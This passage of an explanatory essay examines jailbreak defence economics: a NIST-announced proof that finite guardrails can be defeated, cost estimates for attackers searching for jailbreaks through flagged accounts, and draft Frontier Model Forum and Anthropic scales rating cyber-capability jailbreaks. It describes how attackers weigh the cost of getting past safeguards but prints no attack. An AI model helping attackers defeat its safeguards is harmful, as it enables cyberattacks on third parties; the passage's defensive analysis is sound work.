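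NIST's June 2026 announcement presents the proof as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. Vassilev recommends that providers keep searching for new attacks through red teaming, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. These recommendations are not part of the proof. If every finite set of guardrails could be defeated, so could every updated set, so the case for updating needs other evidence. The paper says only that updating may be effective, because prompts that worked against the old policy may fail against the new one. Peng and colleagues' experiment is much more direct evidence that updating can be effective.

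Vassilev aims to make the cost of finding new exploits exceed attackers' resources. By the cost formula, at 20 cents per flag, a search costs a million dollars in accounts only after five million flags, or ten million queries if half are flagged. At $50 per account, or $5 per flag, it reaches a million dollars after 400,000 queries at the same flag rate. A million dollars would stop most individuals but not a state.

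An attacker's budget and the value of success separately limit how much it will spend searching for an attack. A spammer with plenty of money stops when the search would cost more than the attack would earn. A terrorist group might spend everything it has, in which case only its budget limits it. Once the first person to find an attack publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no search until the provider patches the filter. A high search cost therefore protects a provider for long only if attackers keep their finds private or the provider patches quickly.

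### Rating jailbreaks by how easily attackers can find and use them

Providers who receive many reports also have to decide which attacks to fix first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had a draft scale for this purpose open for comment. It covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes how each receives a score from 0 to 3:

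| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | no better than existing models or tools | close to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | works for one specific action or target | works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber task |
| Ease of deployment | needs an expert to guide it | a novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | anyone can look it up |

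The first two factors measure severity and the others measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, and capability gain carries the most weight. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on it before then.

The factors correspond roughly to parts of the cost calculation. Ease of discovery reflects the cost of the search, and ease of deployment reflects the cost of each later use. Scope affects how many uses the attacker can spread the search cost over. Capability gain is close to $V - V'$, the extra value of this model's answer over the best alternative. The scores only rank these quantities, so a provider can't tell from them whether an attack rated 3 for discovery costs ten times or a thousand times less to find than one rated 2.

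A jailbreak's rating can change even if the jailbreak doesn't, because capability gain depends on the alternatives available to attackers. Anthropic, which published a similar draft scale earlier in 2026, gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have received a high rating, but today it would get zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers as a group are better off, but the jailbreak's rating falls because they can get the same capability elsewhere.

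The discovery score can change even faster. Anthropic's draft gives the lowest score to a technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the highest to one that is already public. A single post can therefore move a jailbreak from the lowest score to the highest. Anthropic's draft also lets a provider raise the overall rating if no fix is likely soon, but the Forum's four factors don't include the time needed for a patch.
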